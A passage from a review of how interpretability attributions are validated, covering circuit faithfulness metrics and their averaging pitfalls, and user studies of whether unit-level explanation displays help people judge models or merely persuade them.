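*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a different problem with CMD, which can penalise a method for a correct finding. Suppose a method correctly finds that the most influential unit strongly opposes the answer and ranks it first. Keeping that unit makes the small circuits favour the wrong answer, so *f* falls below zero and CMD gets worse.

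The results also depend on how well the test matches the method. Methods that used values from contrasting inputs did better than those that used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark itself uses contrasting inputs.

Measuring the exact effect of each connection did not always produce the best ranking. On the name task, this method had a nearly perfect CMD of 0.02 with GPT-2. But with a small Qwen model its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for integrated gradients and 0.72 for random rankings. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a known circuit. In that model, the exact effects had an AUROC of 0.28 for identifying the right connections, worse than the random rankings' 0.44. The researchers tested the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow. They also note that the effect of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect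 of removing many together.

#### Matryoshka Attribution's result

Matryoshka Attribution has an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, on the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set. The method was ahead for every combination of model and task, by 46 to 343 percent.

The method learns its ranking by maximising the same logit difference that CPR measures. It can exceed the full model's logit difference by keeping the parts that support the answer and replacing those that oppose it. Its high CPR is therefore strong evidence only that it finds supporting parts.

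The second measure that Arora and colleagues added, compactness, gives no extra credit for an extreme logit difference and gives small circuits more weight. On this measure, Matryoshka Attribution was either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of unit, whereas its lead on CPR was much larger. Compactness is also more relevant to a short list of units, although it still evaluates one ranking for a whole task.

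### Why an average can't validate one display

A ranking can do well on average and still be wrong for the input being examined. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined a well-known circuit that GPT-2 uses for the name task. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87 percent of the model's logit difference. That figure was an average, and results for single prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

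Two invented prompts show how this can happen:

| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1,100% |
| Average | 2.05 | 2.05 | 100% |

Dividing one average by the other gives 100 percent, although the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Averaging the two percentages would give 588 percent.

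Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that most extreme scores are harmless. They found such scores even when they looked for a separate circuit for each prompt, mainly on prompts where the full model's preference was close to zero. The percentages in the table differ widely, but the circuit is off by exactly 1 logit in both cases. For a single prediction, it is therefore better to report the raw difference and treat percentages with caution when the model hardly preferred one answer.

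This explains the extreme scores, but it doesn't make an average ranking valid for every prompt. Wu and colleagues also found that sentences testing the same grammatical rule activated different circuits depending on their phrasing. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two groups with almost no connections in common. In one case, the researchers tried to use a circuit from one sentence to make the model favour plural verbs in another, but it favoured singular verbs instead. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, similarly found that circuits for single prompts in the name task form distinct clusters that identify the right name in different ways.

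A neuron ranking for a whole task would miss most of the neurons that matter on a single prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* listed the top 10 percent of neurons for each prompt. Neurons that were in the top 10 percent for at least half of a task's prompts made up a median of 3.9 percent of a single prompt's list. The figure was 88.6 percent for attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, but many of these parts were also important for unrelated tasks, so ranking them would reveal little about the task. When integrated gradients was used to score the parts, removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own.

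A circuit that is faithful to a task on average may not be faithful to every prompt in it, as the table shows. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) claims the opposite, that a circuit faithful to a whole task is equally faithful to any prompt in it. This would follow if the tolerance applied to each prompt separately rather than to the average. Validating a display for one input requires running the tests on that input, though tests on similar inputs can show whether the method generally works.

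### From influential units to reasoning

A ranking that passes every test on the right input may still not describe the model's reasoning. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two tasks in one dataset: addition and remembering which object was in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on its own task and −0.17 on the box task, so the two tasks evidently relied on different mechanisms. A single circuit found from the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, but these high scores did not show that it combined two separate mechanisms.

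The same can happen within what people consider one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as questions about the first box and questions about the eighth. Each variant's circuit also worked for the other in only 43 pairs. In a Qwen model, the circuit for the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that box and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

More than one set of units can pass the same check. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* uses the term "circuit non-uniqueness" for cases where two different circuits both preserve a model's performance. If the two have little in common, showing only one as "the" explanation would be misleading.

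To test a description of a model's reasoning, the analyst has to state which intermediate results the model computes and predict what would happen if one of them changed. The second part of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark uses such tests. One tests the hypothesis that a language model adds numbers by carrying a one, as children learn to. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry, while 30 + 47 doesn't. If certain units represent the carry, replacing their values on the first sum with their values on the second should change the model's answer to the first sum from 42 to 32.

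Swapping the units found by the best method made Llama 3.1 8B give the predicted answer 65 percent of the time at the best layer and 54 percent on average across layers. The best figure was 58 percent for ordinary neurons and 55 percent for SAE features. Even at the best layer, about a third of the swaps produced an answer that the carrying hypothesis did not predict. Either the methods had not fully isolated the carry or the model adds numbers in some other way, and a list of the most influential units for 17 + 25 would not show which.

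## Checking what users learn from the display

People can misread a ranking even if it passes every test against the model. For example, they could see that the watermark channels have high scores for the photograph of the safe and conclude that the watermark determined the answer. Researchers have to test readers to find out whether they make such mistakes.

### Designing the test

Each question in the test needs a known answer. For example, the researcher can answer "Did the watermark affect this prediction?" by painting over the watermark and running the model again, but has no such way to answer "How helpful was this display?"

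The test also needs cases in which the suspected cause made no difference. Suppose 20 photographs all have a watermark, but it affected the prediction in only 10 of them:

| Reader | Says "yes" when it had an effect | Says "yes" when it had none | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 50% |
| Guesses | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Learns from the display | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 80% |

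If the test used only the 10 affected photographs, the reader who always says "yes" would get a perfect score.

Some participants should see only the input and the prediction, to check whether people can guess the answer from those alone. Others should see a simpler display, such as a single heat map, to show whether a list of units is worth the extra reading. It is best to assign each person at random to one kind of display, so that nobody applies what they learned from one display to another.

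Accuracy, confidence and time need to be measured separately because a display can improve one and worsen another. Time is a serious constraint for unit-level displays. Chiaburu and colleagues showed 21 people five example images for each of two SAE features and asked them to work out what the features responded to, then estimate activations. The task took 25 minutes on average. At that rate, a list of ten features would take about two hours.

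### Did the black border matter?

Achtibat and colleagues ran a test of this kind in September 2022 with 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They trained two versions of VGG16 on photographs, some of which had a thick black border. Only 30 classes had the border in the first version's training data, so the network could use it as evidence for those classes. Every class had the border in the second version's data, so it did not help distinguish them.

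All the test photographs had the border. The researchers cropped it out to check how much it mattered. Cropping it lowered the first network's logit by at least 20 percent on every photograph, and by 31.2 percent on average. The second network's logit changed by less than 2 percent.

Each participant saw 14 explanations, seven from each network, and said whether the border had affected the prediction. Four groups of 25 saw one heat map per photograph, with a different method used for each group. The fifth group saw a CRP display of the four most relevant channels, each with its own heat map, reference examples and a suggested label.

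With the CRP display, participants were right in 89.1 percent of cases where the border had an effect and 72.6 percent of cases where it had none. The figures were 74.9 and 52.6 percent with Grad-CAM, and 53.7 and 49.7 percent with integrated gradients. People who saw integrated gradients said the border mattered about half the time, whether or not it did. The CRP group did much better but still said it mattered in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no effect.

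| Display | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

The group with the lowest accuracy was the most confident, though only slightly more so than the CRP group. Participants rated the CRP display the least clear, and accuracy was lowest with the two displays they rated clearest. Choosing displays by clarity ratings alone would therefore have meant choosing the wrong ones. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that the amount of information in the CRP display may have overwhelmed some people. They did not report how long participants took.

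The researchers mention that participants probably differed in technical background and knew in advance which artefact to look for, both of which may have affected the results. The second limitation is more important. The study shows that people can use the CRP display to check a suspicion, but an auditor often has to find a problem that nobody suspects yet.

The comparison is also less fair because only the CRP display had suggested labels. An automatic method wrote the labels, and the researchers refined some. A label such as "frame" would almost reveal the answer. Repeating the study without labels would show how much of the advantage came from separating the channels.

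Some of the other groups' errors may have come from the heat maps rather than from participants misreading them. LRP and Grad-CAM occasionally gave the border a lot of relevance in the network that hardly used it, so a participant who read such a map correctly would have given the wrong answer. Testing the maps against the network first would separate the two kinds of error.

The differences in accuracy between CRP and the other methods were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), but the researchers say they chose the group size to make them so. This is good practice if they calculated the size beforehand, but if they added participants until the differences became significant, the *p*-values are too low.

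### Rating concepts and understanding predictions

Many user studies ask people to rate explanations instead of answering questions about the model. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues evaluated the concepts in FaCT this way, and 38 volunteers completed the study. Each volunteer saw 46 sets of the ten images that most activated a concept, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each set matched a single understandable concept. For FaCT's concepts, some participants saw only the images, and others also saw which parts had activated the concept.

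The highlighting helped most with concepts from early layers. Ratings rose by about half a point for those that had averaged 2.5 or less without it, and by 2.5 points for a concept that responds to upward curves.

Some of this rise probably isn't due to the highlighting. Only about four people rated each version of a concept, so some concepts got low ratings by chance. A second group of raters would tend to rate those concepts higher even if they saw the same images. Comparing the ratings for all concepts, not just the low-rated ones, would avoid this problem.

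The study also measured only how interpretable the concepts seemed. Someone who took a "muzzle" concept to mean "dog" could still give it a 5. Participants didn't answer questions about the network's predictions, so the ratings can't show whether they understood those predictions any better.

*ConEx* (2026) describes a study in which 58 people saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching explanation from five candidates. Because the task had right answers, it gives better evidence that people understood the concepts, but it still doesn't test whether they understood what the concepts contributed to a prediction.

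*Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) came closer to testing this. Participants saw only a model's active concepts, coloured by their contributions, and judged whether its prediction was correct. The study was meant to validate a measure that scores models higher for being accurate and for using only a few concepts that are in the image. This measure matched people's trust better than standard metrics did. But many of the tested models were accurate while relying on concepts that were not in the image. A reader who saw such concepts would have good reason to distrust the model, even when its answer was right.

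The choice of participants also matters. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) reports ratings from 100 people but notes that suitable participants are hard to find because explanations of single neurons are meant for researchers and developers. *ConceptViz* (2025) describes a study with a more suitable group, 12 computer science students who had taken part in research on language models. They tried an interface for exploring SAE features, and the study evaluated how useful and usable it was.

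### Ordinary users and their chatbots

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested a display by asking 80 adults in the United States to design a chatbot for emotional support. Each participant wrote a system prompt, the instructions that a model reads before a conversation, for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. Before chatting, 42 participants saw a circular chart of the personality traits that their prompt was likely to produce. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

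To make the chart, the researchers prompted the model to show a trait, such as empathy, and then its opposite. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gives a direction **b** for the trait. If **a** is the activation vector at the last token of the user's system prompt, the trait's score is

score = **a** · **b** / ‖**b**‖

The researchers then rescaled the scores so that users could compare traits. A chart of these scores forecasts how the chatbot will generally behave before it has written anything, rather than ranking units for one output. The scores measure how active each direction is but not how much it contributes to any particular answer.

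Before the chart appeared, all 80 participants predicted how strongly their prompt would produce each trait. Their predictions correlated with the scores but were on average too high or too low for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic and honest than the scores indicated, and less serious and sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree with users).

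This shows that participants disagreed with the scores, but they may still have been right about the chatbots. The researchers had checked the scores on artificial prompts written to express each trait at five levels. The level explained 73 to 90 percent of the variation in the scores for five traits, including empathy, but only 34 percent for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. The researchers also say that the way they converted participants' ratings to the scale of the scores may have exaggerated the errors.

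After chatting for ten minutes, people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot more than the other group did (5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13, *p* = 0.042). However, they were no more confident that they could predict its unintended behaviour. They also revised their prompts about as often and ended up with similar chatbots. They still rated the chart's helpfulness 5.98 out of 7, and most wanted to use it again.

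The chart may not have caused the difference in trust. The change in trust from before the chat to after it did not differ significantly between the groups, so part of the gap may have existed from the start. The difference in trust was also the only significant one among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

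The study also leaves open the most important question, whether the chart made participants' expectations more accurate, because they predicted the traits only before seeing it. One participant noticed that the chart showed honesty as a low priority despite an explicit request for it, and the chatbot then presented false information. The chart is meant to give this kind of warning, but this is only one case.

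### Doctors and card players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readable units help people make better decisions. The study used concept bottleneck models, which first score a list of concepts chosen by people and then compute the answer from those scores alone. Users saw the concept scores next to the model's suggestion. Some could also intervene on a unit in a simple way, by moving a slider to change its score and seeing whether the suggestion changed.

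In one study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology judged 10 photographs of skin conditions, with help from a model that was right on 7 of them. In the other, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Some played with a model that was 99 percent accurate in tests, and others with one that was 81 percent accurate. Some groups in the blackjack study saw the model's suggestions without any explanation.

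The explanations led people to agree with the model more often, but their decisions did not become significantly more accurate. Adding sliders to the concept scores made little difference to accuracy, but using them often increased trust, which was sometimes misplaced. People had to interact with a model several times to understand how it made decisions, and it didn't combine the concepts as a person would. A dermatologist can confirm from a photograph that the skin is scaly, as the model indicates, but this doesn't show whether the model gives scaliness a sensible weight.

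Few participants used the sliders much. In the blackjack study, only 23 of the 52 people who had them ever moved one. The dermatology study had only 12 doctors, so it could also have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

Agreement is an imperfect measure of trust, because people may agree with a model simply because they had already reached the same answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a way around this, which is to record a person's decision both before and after they see the advice. Only cases where the first decision differs from the advice can show reliance:

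| First decision | Advice | Person switches to the advice | Person keeps the first decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

### More persuaded, but no more discerning

A 2026 study of 46 physicians used this kind of scoring. It tested answers from a language model, some of which came with a supporting citation, and did not involve a display of units. But it shows how supporting material can affect people's judgement. According to *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the model's help raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent overall. These are the shares of cases in which they switched to the model's answer:

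| | Without a citation | With a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong at first | 34% | 77% |
| Model wrong, physician right at first | 8% | 65% |
| Difference | 26 points | 12 points |

With citations, the physicians accepted more good advice but also far more bad advice, and they were worse at telling the two apart. The answers with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole effect. Still, a list of plausible units next to an answer could have a similar effect, since it also makes the answer look well supported.

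Better decisions are weak evidence that people understand a model. If a doctor is right 70 percent of the time and a model 90 percent, the doctor can reach 90 percent by accepting every answer the model gives, without reading any explanation. For this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses a stricter definition that requires people to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

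### Do displays inform or persuade?

Karny and colleagues argue that a display can be valuable even if it gives users no more control, because it supports informed consent. In their view, people saw evidence of how their prompts affected the model and could make a better-informed decision about using it. This argument holds only if users learned something correct from the display, which the study did not test. A scientific-looking chart of random scores might have raised trust just as much.

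*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased predictions made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and standard explanations did not prevent the harm. Biecek and Samek (2025) point out in *Model Science* that people can deliberately manipulate explanations to hide a model's biased reasoning. A persuasive display would make such manipulation more effective.

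But distrust can also lead to bad decisions. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* also cites studies of second-opinion systems in which people ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. If a model is usually right, a display that only persuades people to follow it may still improve their decisions on average, though it will make the model's mistakes harder to catch.

Whether a display informs people probably depends on how easily they can check what it shows. Earlier research cited in the same paper found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than accepting it unchecked. This may explain why the CRP display did well in the border study, where participants knew what to look for and could see whether any of the top channels responded to it. In Furby's studies, people could check the concepts but could not easily judge how the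 model weighted them.

Showing where explanations disagree may also make people more careful. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) puts several explanations of the same model side by side, and three specialists found this useful for avoiding overtrust in the model's predictions. The explanations concerned the inputs of a much simpler kind of model, and three opinions are not a test of accuracy, but the same approach could work for unit scores.

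Another option is to have people commit to an answer before they see the model's. Designs that force people to think in this way can reduce over-reliance, though they make a tool less pleasant to use. In a study, this also gives researchers each person's initial answer, which they need to measure reliance.

The most direct way to test whether the display informs users or only persuades them would be to use a placebo. Some participants would see the real display, and others would see the same units with shuffled scores. If both groups trusted the model equally and answered questions about it equally well, participants would have learned nothing from the scores. The researchers would have to tell participants about the shuffling afterwards, and they shouldn't run the test where real decisions depend on the display.
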